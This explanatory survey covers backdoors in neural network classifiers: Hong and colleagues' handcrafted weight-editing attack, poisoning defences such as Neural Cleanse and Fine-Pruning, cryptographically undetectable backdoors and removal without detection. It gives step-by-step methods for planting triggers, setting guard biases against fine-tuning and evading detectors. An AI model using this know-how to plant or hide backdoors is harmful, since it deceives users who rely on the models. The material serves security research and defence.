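The general formulas in the paper's appendix seem to contain an error. They give the bias as −max(w₁, w₂) + ε for AND and −min(w₁, w₂) − ε for OR, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and ε is a small number. With weights of 1 and ε = 0.1, the AND neuron would have a bias of −0.9 and would output 0.1 when only one input is 1, although it should output 0. The OR neuron would have a bias of −1.1 and would output 0 in the same case, although it should output a positive number. Swapping the signs of ε fixes both formulas.

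An attacker can combine these gates into any logical rule. Suppose the trigger is a dark pixel next to a bright one, so that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. A NOT neuron computes 1 − x₁, and an AND neuron combines the result with x₂:

max(0, (1 − x₁) + x₂ − 1).

The AND neuron outputs 1 when the first pixel is dark and the second is bright, and 0 for the other three combinations. A large weight from this neuron to the target label raises that label's logit whenever the trigger appears. The whole backdoor consists of a few numbers that the attacker can calculate by hand.

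### What makes a trained model harder

In an empty network, the attacker could use any neurons for this. In a trained one, most neurons already contribute to the original task, and their inputs vary continuously instead of being 0 or 1. Hong and colleagues describe four difficulties. First, careless changes reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Second, if the changes are tiny, as in the attack by Garg and colleagues, a defender can erase the backdoor by fine-tuning the model or adding random noise to its weights. Third, if the attacker makes large changes to a few weights, as Rakin and colleagues did, those weights stand out, and a defender can find them or cap their values. Fourth, the edited model may still show signs that existing detectors look for, or may keep its backdoor where existing clean-up methods target.

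They therefore look for parts that are not essential to the model, and make changes there that are large enough to withstand noise but no larger than the weights already in the same layer. The first three of the procedure's seven steps concern the convolutional layers, and the other four the fully connected layers.

1. Set the output of each filter to zero in turn, measure accuracy on some sample images, and note the filters whose loss costs little.
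2. Write the trigger's pattern into a few of these filters in the first layer, usually one to three.
3. Run clean and triggered images through the altered network, take the average difference between their outputs as the new pattern, and write it into filters of the next layer. Continue to the last convolutional layer.
4. Set each neuron in the fully connected layers to zero in turn, and keep as candidates the ones whose loss does not reduce accuracy.
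5. In each layer, pick the candidates that best distinguish triggered from clean images, usually 3% to 10% of the layer's neurons, and strengthen the connections that carry the trigger's signal to them.
6. Lower the biases of these neurons until they are silent on most clean images.
7. Raise the weights from these neurons to the target label's logit.

None of these steps trains the weights. The attacker uses the sample images only to measure accuracy and activations. Hong and colleagues found that they could alter any one of about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network with an accuracy loss of at most 5%. Deleting many of these filters at once would do far more damage, but the attacker needs only a handful.

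### Filters that match the trigger

The second step works because a filter responds most strongly to an image patch that resembles its weights. For example, a 2×2 checkerboard trigger might have bright pixels (1) at the top left and bottom right and dark pixels (0) in the other two corners. The matching filter has weights of 1 where the trigger is bright and −1 where it is dark. The weighted sum is 1 + 1 = 2 on the trigger, but it is 0 on a plain bright patch (1 − 1 − 1 + 1), on a plain dark patch, and on a vertical edge with both left pixels bright and both right pixels dark (1 − 1).

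Ordinary photographs contain many plain areas and edges but few tiny checkerboards, so this filter responds weakly to most clean images. A solid white square works less well as a trigger for this method because a filter that matches it also responds to any other bright area. Hong and colleagues likewise found that unusual patterns produced a clearer difference between clean and triggered images.

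The attacker scales the new filter so that its weights stay within the layer's existing range. If a test shows that deleting the least active filters would also remove the new one, the attacker writes the pattern into a different filter.

### Measuring and increasing the separation

By the fully connected layers, the trigger's signal has mixed with everything else in the image. To measure how well a neuron still distinguishes images with the trigger from clean ones, Hong and colleagues record its activations on the same images with and without the trigger, fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to each set, and calculate how much the two curves overlap. They define the separation as one minus the overlap, so 0 means the trigger makes no difference to the neuron and 1 means the two sets of activations do not overlap at all.

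If both curves have the same standard deviation σ and their means are a distance d apart, the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose one input to a neuron comes from an earlier part of the backdoor, has a weight of 0.7, and is 0 on clean images and 1 on triggered ones. The neuron's other inputs add an amount with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across images. The means are then 0.2 for clean images and 0.9 for triggered ones, the overlap is 2Φ(−0.7) = 0.48, and the separation is only 0.52. A threshold that caught most triggered images would also catch many clean ones.

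Multiplying the weight by 4 leaves the clean mean at 0.2 but raises the triggered mean to 3.0, a difference of 2.8. The overlap drops to 2Φ(−2.8) = 0.005, so the separation is 0.995, just above the 0.99 that the attack requires. When the standard deviations are equal, a separation of 0.99 requires the means to be at least 5.2 standard deviations apart.

This only works if the input varies little on clean images, because increasing its weight also amplifies that variation. The attacker therefore works from the front of the network to the back, making sure each layer separates triggered images from clean ones well before relying on it in the next. If increasing the weight is not enough, the attacker can also shrink the weights of the neuron's other inputs to reduce the background variation. If an earlier neuron is more active on clean images than on triggered ones, the attacker flips the sign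 of its weight, which is the NOT gate from the simple construction.

### A worked example of the last two steps

In a simplified case where the neuron's activation is exactly 0.2 on every clean image and 3.0 on every triggered one, the attacker adds a bias of −0.2. The clean activation becomes max(0, 0.2 − 0.2) = 0, and the triggered one becomes 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. Hong and colleagues call this the guard bias because it helps protect the backdoor from fine-tuning.

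The attacker then gives the connection from the neuron to the target label a weight of 5. On a clean image this adds 5 × 0 = 0 to the target's logit, so this step doesn't change the model's answer. On a triggered image it adds 5 × 2.8 = 14. If the correct label had a logit of 10 and all the others, including the target, had 0, the target now has 14 and softmax gives it a probability of 98%.

Without the guard bias, the same weight would add 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the target's logit on every clean image. The model would misclassify a few more images as the target label, and fine-tuning would start to correct these mistakes. For a clean image with a different label, the slope of the loss with respect to the output weight is the target's probability times the neuron's activation. If the target's probability is 0.01, the slope is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so training on each such image would lower the weight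 slightly. With the guard bias, the activation is 0, so the slope is also 0 and the weight stays at 5.

ReLU protects the weights leading into the neuron in a similar way. The slope of the loss with respect to one of these weights is the product of three numbers: the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation, the slope of ReLU at the neuron's sum, and the input that the weight multiplies. ReLU's slope is 0 for negative sums, and software also uses 0 when the sum is exactly zero, as in this example. The product is therefore 0 on every clean image.

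Hong and colleagues argue that neurons in earlier layers need no such protection because the gradients reaching them will be zero, but this holds only for gradients that pass back through a guarded neuron. An earlier neuron usually feeds ordinary neurons too, and gradients from those can still change its weights during the user's training, weakening the trigger's signal before it reaches the guarded neuron. The guard bias also doesn't prevent fine-tuning from raising the logits of other labels.

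### When clean activations vary

Real activations differ from image to image. If the neuron's sums on clean images average 0.2, a guard bias of −0.2 silences the neuron only on images with below-average sums. With the standard deviation of 0.5 from the earlier example, half of the clean images would still activate the neuron. Its average activation on those images would be about 0.4, which would add about 2 to the target's logit, and all of them would produce gradients during fine-tuning.

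The attacker therefore sets the bias lower, at

−μ − kσ,

where μ is the mean on clean images and σ is the standard deviation. Hong and colleagues used values of k between about 1 and 3. The table continues the example with μ = 0.2, σ = 0.5, an average triggered sum of 3.0 before the bias, and an output weight of 5.

| k | Guard bias | Clean images that still activate the neuron | Average sum on triggered images | Added to the target logit |
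|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 50% | 2.8 | 14 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 16% | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 2.3% | 1.8 | 9 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 0.1% | 1.3 | 6.5 |

A lower bias protects the backdoor better from fine-tuning but weakens its effect. At k = 2, a user who fine-tunes on 10,000 clean images would have about 230 that activate the neuron and can change its weights. At k = 3 there would be only about 13, but the average boost to the target's logit is less than half its value at k = 0. The boost also varies between triggered images, and at k = 3 it would range from about 1.6 to 11.4 for 95% of them. If the correct label's logit is 10, this neuron alone would usually fail to change the answer.

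The attacker can compensate with a larger output weight, up to the layer's existing maximum, or with several neurons whose contributions add up. If most of these neurons must activate together to lift the target above the correct label, the last layer acts as an AND gate, and a clean image that activates one of them by chance has little effect. A wider separation in the earlier steps also helps because it leaves more room for the guard bias.

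All these figures describe images like the attacker's samples. If the user fine-tunes on a different kind of image, the clean sums may have a higher mean or vary more, and the neuron could activate more often than the attacker planned.

### Fitting the trigger to the network

For larger networks, Hong and colleagues used a variant that leaves the convolutional layers alone and changes the trigger instead. They call it the meet-in-the-middle attack, after a technique in cryptography that works forwards and backwards at the same time. The attacker picks a layer i and adjusts the trigger's pixels to increase the average of

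|f_i(x′) − f_i(x)|

over the sample images. Here f_i(x) is the list of activations at layer i for a clean image x, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and the bars mean adding up the sizes of the differences. Once the trigger causes a large difference at that layer, the attacker edits the fully connected layers that follow, as in steps 4 to 7.

The adjustment takes 50 rounds, each of which moves every pixel of the trigger by 2 levels, on the scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that increases the difference. No pixel can move by more than 100 levels in total, so a white pixel can darken only to 155. The attacker still chooses the trigger's position and starting pattern. The paper describes the trigger and the weights as jointly optimised, but in the published algorithm the attacker finishes the trigger before editing any weights.

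The meet-in-the-middle attack resembles the trojaning attack, but Liu and colleagues fitted their trigger on an empty background. The meet-in-the-middle attack compares real images with and without the trigger, so it accounts for the rest of the picture from the start. It requires some sample images, but no retraining or reconstructed training data.

### Results

The experiments covered four datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and a collection of under 6,500 photographs of public figures. The four kinds of network ranged from a small fully connected one to Inception-ResNet, a deep face recognition model. The target label was always 0. Three triggers were 4-by-4-pixel patches in the lower right corner: a solid square, a checkerboard and a random pattern. The fourth was a watermark. Each table cell gives the clean accuracy after the attack, followed by the attack success rate, both in percent.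 A dash means that Hong and colleagues report no result, either because the trigger did not suit the data or because both their attack and ordinary poisoning failed.

| Network and images | Optimised trigger | Original accuracy | Square | Checkerboard | Random | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | 97 | 95 / 100 | 94 / 100 | – | – |
| Fully connected, SVHN | No | 81 | 81 / 96 | 81 / 100 | 80 / 100 | – |
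| Convolutional, SVHN | No | 89 | – | 88 / 100 | 86 / 99 | – |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92 | 91 / 99 | 91 / 97 | 91 / 96 | 91 / 100 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92 | – | – | – | 92 / 100 |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | Yes | 98 | – | – | – | 99 / 99 |

In all 13 reported cases, the backdoor worked on at least 96% of triggered images. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points, and the face model gained a point. The paper reports a loss of under 3%, but two entries in its table show a drop of exactly 3 points, possibly because of rounding. MNIST is the easiest of the four tasks but had one of the largest losses. Its network has only 32 neurons in the first layer, so 3% to 10% of them is between one and three neurons, and such a small network probably has few neurons it doesn't need.

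Only seven of these cases used a fixed trigger, and all seven involved pictures of digits. For photographs of objects and faces, the attacker had to adjust the trigger to the network. As in the trojaning attack, this makes it harder to use an existing object as the trigger.

The table also has 11 dashes for missing results. A small patch in the corner of an image has little effect on the face network, because corners rarely contain any part of a face and the network's output mostly depends little on them. It is less clear why three of the four triggers have no result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Garg and colleagues had already reached success rates near 100% with a corner patch on the same dataset and the same family of networks, although their attack retrained the weights.

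Hong and colleagues compared their handcrafted attack with ordinary poisoning under the same conditions. Overall, editing the weights by hand did no less damage to the model than poisoning it. The poisoned models had better clean accuracy in seven of the 13 cases, the handcrafted ones in two, and the two attacks were level in the other four. The handcrafted attack did best on the fully connected SVHN network with a square trigger, where it left accuracy at 81% and worked on 96% of triggered images. Poisoning reduced that network's accuracy to 74% and worked on 93% of triggered images.

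The handcrafted attack's clearer advantage was that it required fewer images. It used 50 to 250 sample images, whereas the poisoned models needed the trigger in 5% to 20% of their training data, or 3,000 to 12,000 images for MNIST. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the handcrafted attack reached a 100% success rate with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result.

Poisoning can take fewer samples than it did here. Chen and colleagues needed only 57 poisoned pictures among 600,000 for a backdoor triggered by one pair of sunglasses. A poisoner has to get the samples into somebody's training data, while a weight editor only looks at them but must be able to read and change every weight. The samples in these experiments came from the datasets' test images. In practice an attacker would use pictures from the internet, which might match the model's data less closely.

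The attack also took only a few minutes for the small networks and about an hour for Inception-ResNet on a laptop without a separate graphics processor. The trojaning attack had taken 87 hours on its face network, mostly to reconstruct training images, a step that an attacker with a few hundred samples can skip. An attacker can therefore build several versions of a backdoor in a day and test each one against known defences before publishing the model. Hong and colleagues did this and concluded that no defence can stop every possible backdoor.

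## 2018 to 2024: Defences built against poisoning, and the limits of detection

The first dedicated defences against backdoors appeared in 2018, and researchers tested them on backdoors introduced through training. Each defence looks for a side effect of that training. Someone who edits weights by hand can avoid some of these side effects, as Hong and colleagues set out to show. They also claimed that no defence can stop every backdoor, and cryptographers and learning theorists have examined more precise versions of that claim.

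### Filtering the training data

A network gives a poisoned picture the same label as genuine pictures of the target class, but it does so because of the trigger, since the picture's other features belong to another class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a filter based on this difference. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the examples with one label, and records each example's activations in the last hidden layer. The defender then compresses these activations to a few numbers per example and uses the k-means algorithm to split the examples into two groups. K-means repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its group. If the label is the attacker's target, the poisoned examples should end up together.

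*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means finds two groups even in clean data, so the defender needs a further test. One option is the silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the groups are. With a subtle trigger, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images, the activations of poisoned and clean images overlap too much for clustering to separate them.

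*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test on unpoisoned networks in which the researchers had found patterns that acted like triggers. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the same kind of trace with a different method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, describes the steps. For each label, the defender averages the examples' internal activations and subtracts the average from each example's activations. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The defender scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that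 direction, removes the highest scorers and retrains the model.

Suppose a tenth of the examples with one label are poisoned. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, but the poisoned group is centred 5 units from the clean one. The variance along the line between the centres is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the calculation picks out that line. Poisoned examples then score about 21 on average and clean ones 1.25. If the centres were only 1 unit apart, the variance along the line would be 1.09, and ordinary variation among the clean pictures could easily hide the difference.

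In the experiments by Tran and colleagues, the groups were far enough apart that the filter often removed all the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images that carry correct labels and do not show the trigger. They specified which class was poisoned and let the filter flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half at best.

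Both filters need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. Even with that data, they would miss a handcrafted backdoor, which leaves no trace there.

### Removing idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) modifies the model instead. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had observed in their earlier paper, *BadNets*, that some neurons were active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, the defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and deletes them one by one, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The next ones disable the backdoor. The defender stops when clean accuracy starts to fall.

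Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by 4% cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% on a face recognition network, from 77% to 13% on a speech network and from 98% to 35% on a traffic sign detector. However, an attacker who expects pruning can use a "pruning-aware" attack. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the deleted neurons with lowered biases so that they stay idle. The defender then deletes these idle neurons, while the backdoor remains in neurons that the network needs. On the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before pruning affected the backdoor.

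But fine-tuning can change the neurons that clean images activate, so the combined defence prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
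| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The traffic sign results look worse partly because any wrong label counted as a success for that attack. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg assumed an attacker who could set weights by hand, but they tested only backdoors created by training. They also warned that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor.

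### Searching for the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model and some clean images. Their method relies on the fact that a backdoor reduces how much an image must change to get the target label. Making a model classify every digit as a "4" normally takes large changes, but if a backdoor links a small white square to that label, adding the square is enough. The defender therefore looks for the smallest pattern that produces each label and checks whether one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

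For a suspected target label t, the defender uses gradient descent to choose a mask m and a pattern D that minimise

ℓ(t, f((1 − m)x + mD)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model f gives the altered image the label t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets how much size matters. The mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because gradient descent cannot work with a strict choice between the two. The search adjusts λ as it goes so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

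The defender repeats this for every label and looks for outliers among the sizes. Wang and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation for a bell-shaped distribution. An index above 2 marks the label as infected if its pattern is smaller than the median.

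Suppose ten labels have patterns of sizes 15, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 80, 82, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5 and the MAD is 8.5, so the first label's index is 58.5 / 12.6 = 4.6, well above the threshold. The second label's index is only 1.1. If the attacker had used a larger trigger, so that the smallest size was 50 instead of 15, the index would be 1.9 and the model would pass.

Wang and colleagues tested four models with BadNets backdoors and two that the trojaning attack's inventors had released. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor in a face model with 1,283 people. For the BadNets models, the reconstructed triggers appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. For the trojaned models, they appeared elsewhere and were much smaller. In one case, the reconstructed trigger had a size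 of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. Many patterns apparently activate the neurons that the trojaning attack uses, and the search finds the smallest.

The defender can also use a reconstructed trigger to repair the model, by stamping it on clean images, keeping their correct labels and training the model on them for one epoch (one pass through the data). This cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% or less on all six models. Training on clean images alone left the BadNets backdoors working more than 93% of the time, but cut the success rate on the two trojaned models to 10.9% and 0%. The trojaning attack changes only the last layers, which may be why a little training undoes it.

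Wang and colleagues also tested ways to evade their own defence. It could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST, and up to 39% on a face recognition model with 1,283 people. It became unreliable when more than 8 of 43 traffic sign labels had backdoors, because the infected labels no longer stood out. To find a trigger that affects only one class of picture, the defence has to search separately for every pair of labels.

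### Handcrafted backdoors against these defences

Hong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times on each of a set of handcrafted MNIST models with checkerboard triggers of various sizes. When the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, the detection rate was at most 10%, and the backdoor still worked on more than 98% of triggered images. With an 8-by-8 trigger, the detection rate fell to zero once the attacker had weakened the backdoor to a success rate of 93%. Weakening the backdoor helps because Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on 99% of images, and the attacker's own trigger no longer does. The search therefore finds a larger pattern, which stands out less.

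Neither trick depends on editing weights. A 12-by-12 trigger covers 144 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, or 18%, which is the limit Wang and colleagues had already reported. Someone who poisons data could enlarge the trigger in the same way. Both tricks also have drawbacks, since a trigger that large is easy to see and a weakened backdoor sometimes fails.

The fine-tuning test is a better check on handcrafting, because the guard bias is designed to resist fine-tuning by keeping the backdoor's neurons inactive on clean images. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs on clean test images. They report that handcrafted backdoors lost about 11% of their success rate, while poisoned ones lost up to 16%, but in their tables the largest loss for a handcrafted model is only 9 points, from 97% to 88%. Handcrafted backdoors did better than poisoned ones in nine of 12 comparisons and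 worse in one, and never led by more than 6 points.

This is a modest advantage, and the test favoured the attacker because the sample images used to build the backdoors also came from the test sets. The attacker had therefore set the guard biases for the same kind of image that the user later trained on. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning will always succeed as a defence if it goes on long enough, because in the limit it amounts to training from scratch.

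The results against Fine-Pruning were mixed. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, when the defence had lowered clean accuracy by 5%.

| Images and trigger | Poisoned model | Handcrafted model |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69 | 96 |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98 | 81 |

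The difference may come from how the backdoors were built. For SVHN, the attacker had chosen filters that survived a pruning test. The meet-in-the-middle attack used for CIFAR-10 leaves the filters unchanged, so pruning could delete filters the trigger depended on.

The poisoned backdoors also survived surprisingly well. They still worked on at least 69% of triggered images, whereas in the original Fine-Pruning experiments the defence had cut the success rate of targeted backdoors to 2% or less. Fine-tuning usually restores the accuracy lost in pruning, so a remaining loss of 5% suggests that Hong and colleagues did little fine-tuning after they pruned. Their results may therefore understate how well the full defence works.

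Hong and colleagues also pruned only convolutional layers. The guard bias makes neurons in the fully connected layers idle on most clean images, and Fine-Pruning removes idle neurons. A defender who extended the pruning to those layers might remove the guarded neurons first, unless the attacker had also prepared decoys. Hong and colleagues do not report such a test.

Handcrafted backdoors held up better in other tests. Adding enough random noise to the weights to lower clean accuracy by 5% still left every handcrafted backdoor working at least 98% of the time. Capping the largest weights left success rates of at least 86%, although the paper's main text gives 98% for both methods. The researchers also searched for patterns that worked as unintended triggers. In fully connected networks, the patterns they found worked on 44% to 97% of images in models backdoored by poisoning, but on only 13%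 to 19% in handcrafted ones. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the results for the two kinds of model hardly differed.

All of these are small image classifiers, and the Neural Cleanse test used only handwritten digits.

### The claim that no defence can work

Hong and colleagues rule out a defence against all backdoors, but they appear to accept that for any single backdoored network, some defence could detect the backdoor. On this reading, whoever acts second has the advantage. An attacker who knows the defence can design around it, but a published model doesn't change, so defenders can examine it years later with methods the attacker never saw.

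The paper's experiments support only part of this claim. They show that an attacker who knows a particular defence can often weaken or evade it, with tolerable drawbacks. A few evasions on small models cannot rule out all future defences, and the paper gives two further arguments for the general claim.

Hong and colleagues think a model's weights resemble a compiled program more than they resemble an image with adversarial changes. A company that commissions a program and receives only the compiled file cannot expect an automatic tool to find and remove every hidden function. Someone who edits a model also has more freedom than someone who alters an image, because they can set millions of weights to any value, while the image changes may be limited to 3% for each of 1,024 pixels.

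The analogy between programs and neural networks is stronger for detecting backdoors than for removing them. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had drawn the opposite lesson from the same comparison in 2018. At that time, a person had to rewrite part of a program by hand, whereas a user with some clean data could partly retrain a network automatically, with much less computation than training it from scratch. The owner of a network therefore has a way to overwrite a hidden function without finding it.

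The other argument is that verifying whether a neural network has a given property is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network and property. For recurrent networks, which can run indefinitely, some properties are not computable at all.

But these results concern worst cases, and a problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the instances that arise in practice are easy. To use this hardness, an attacker would have to produce networks that are hard to check and still know the trigger. NP-hardness provides no method for doing this, but cryptography does, because its purpose is to create problems that are easy only for whoever holds the key.

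### Backdoors with a cryptographic key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling models from a malicious training procedure apart from models from an honest one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has a black-box version, in which the algorithm can only query the model, and a much stronger white-box version, in which it can read every weight.

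Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker treats each input as three parts: most of the data w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a block σ where a signature can go. The altered model is

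h′(w, y, σ) = the answer that y encodes, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),
h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise,

where h is the original model. A part of the network that runs beside the original does the checking, with neurons that act as logic gates. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the input and writes the signature into σ. With a 512-bit signature stored in the last binary digits of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this would alter at most 513 of 150,528 numbers, each by the smallest possible step.

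The trigger is different for every input, so a search like Neural Cleanse has no fixed pattern to find. An ordinary input contains a valid signature only with negligible probability, so the altered model is as accurate as the original. The proof assumes that such signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that there are.

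An inspector who can read the weights may well see that the network contains a signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. The construction also changes the architecture, as TrojanNet does. But even with the full model, no efficient algorithm that lacks the secret key can find an input on which the altered and original models give different outputs.

Their second construction does hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights, but only in a special kind of network. In the random Fourier features method, the first layer is random and stays fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier takes the sign of

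Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers, bᵢ is a random shift and the dot stands for the inner product. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully except in how the lists gᵢ are drawn. For a secret pattern s, each gᵢ · s comes out very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input therefore moves every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the bracket was 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 3.5, the bracket becomes 3.6 and the cosine −0.81. All the terms change sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

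The tampered lists look random. Telling them from honest ones would require solving problems about short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The guarantee holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, based on a different hardness assumption.

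| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Networks with a random, fixed first layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Hidden from someone who only sends queries | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden from someone who reads the weights | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Seeing triggered inputs helps others to trigger it | No | Yes, the difference between the two inputs is the key |
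| Survives further gradient descent | Yes, in most natural versions | Open question |

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent by combining three copies of it through a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and the gradient is zero. Enough fine-tuning therefore does not always remove a backdoor, but this trick is easy to notice because the network is three times as large and the user's training has no effect on it.

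The 2022 results show that detection can be impossible in principle for some models that people could train in practice. They do not establish that a backdoor can be invisible to someone who reads the weights of an ordinary deep network, where all the layers change during training. They also do not apply to the handcrafted backdoor of Hong and colleagues, which has a fixed trigger and uses no cryptography.

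### Proving how a model was trained

Hong and colleagues suggest replacing the search for backdoors with a proof, supplied by the trainer, that the weights came from the training procedure the customer prescribed. The trainer could use a cryptographic tool such as a zk-SNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly, which reveals nothing else about the computation. A handcrafted edit made after training would invalidate the proof.

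In 2022, Hong and colleagues judged that proofs of how a model was trained were possible in principle but not yet efficient. Training involves an enormous number of operations, and hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run, so even an honest trainer may be unable to reproduce the same weights.

The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the attacker in the random-feature backdoor runs the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. Such proofs suit a customer who knows exactly what training to order and lacks only the computers, but they are much harder to use when the trainer also provides the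 expertise. If the training data is poisoned, an honest run will still produce a backdoor.

### Removal without detection

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. All three results are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common final result makes an error very unlikely. The user never finds out which inputs P gets wrong. An attacker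 who has corrupted the result for one particular x and y gains almost nothing, because the user is very unlikely to run P on that pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to models by replacing the input with several random ones. Each looks like an ordinary input, so the model's output for it is probably correct, and these outputs can be combined to give the answer for the original input. An older defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. It fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of that input, which may be too small a region to affect overall accuracy.

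The method needs only query access and assumes nothing about the model except what the user can check, such as its average accuracy. But it requires the true answers to have a simple mathematical structure. The 2024 proofs cover answers close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a yes-or-no function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. No such structure is known for tasks like recognising a stop sign in a photograph, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

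### Catching the trigger in use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask an easier question than whether a model has a backdoor. Their defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a kind of input and an original function f from some class of functions.
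2. Chance picks an input x\*, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a function f\* from the same class that differs from f at x\* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the entire function. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could easily make detection impossible.

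Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, and not otherwise. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, and equals the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible yes-or-no combination.

The defender wins by relearning the function from its own outputs. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict the output for the input being checked, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's output, the defender rejects the input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs and still have at least a four-in-five chance of missing every input whose output was altered.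 Under the proof, the defender then has about a 98.5% chance of winning.

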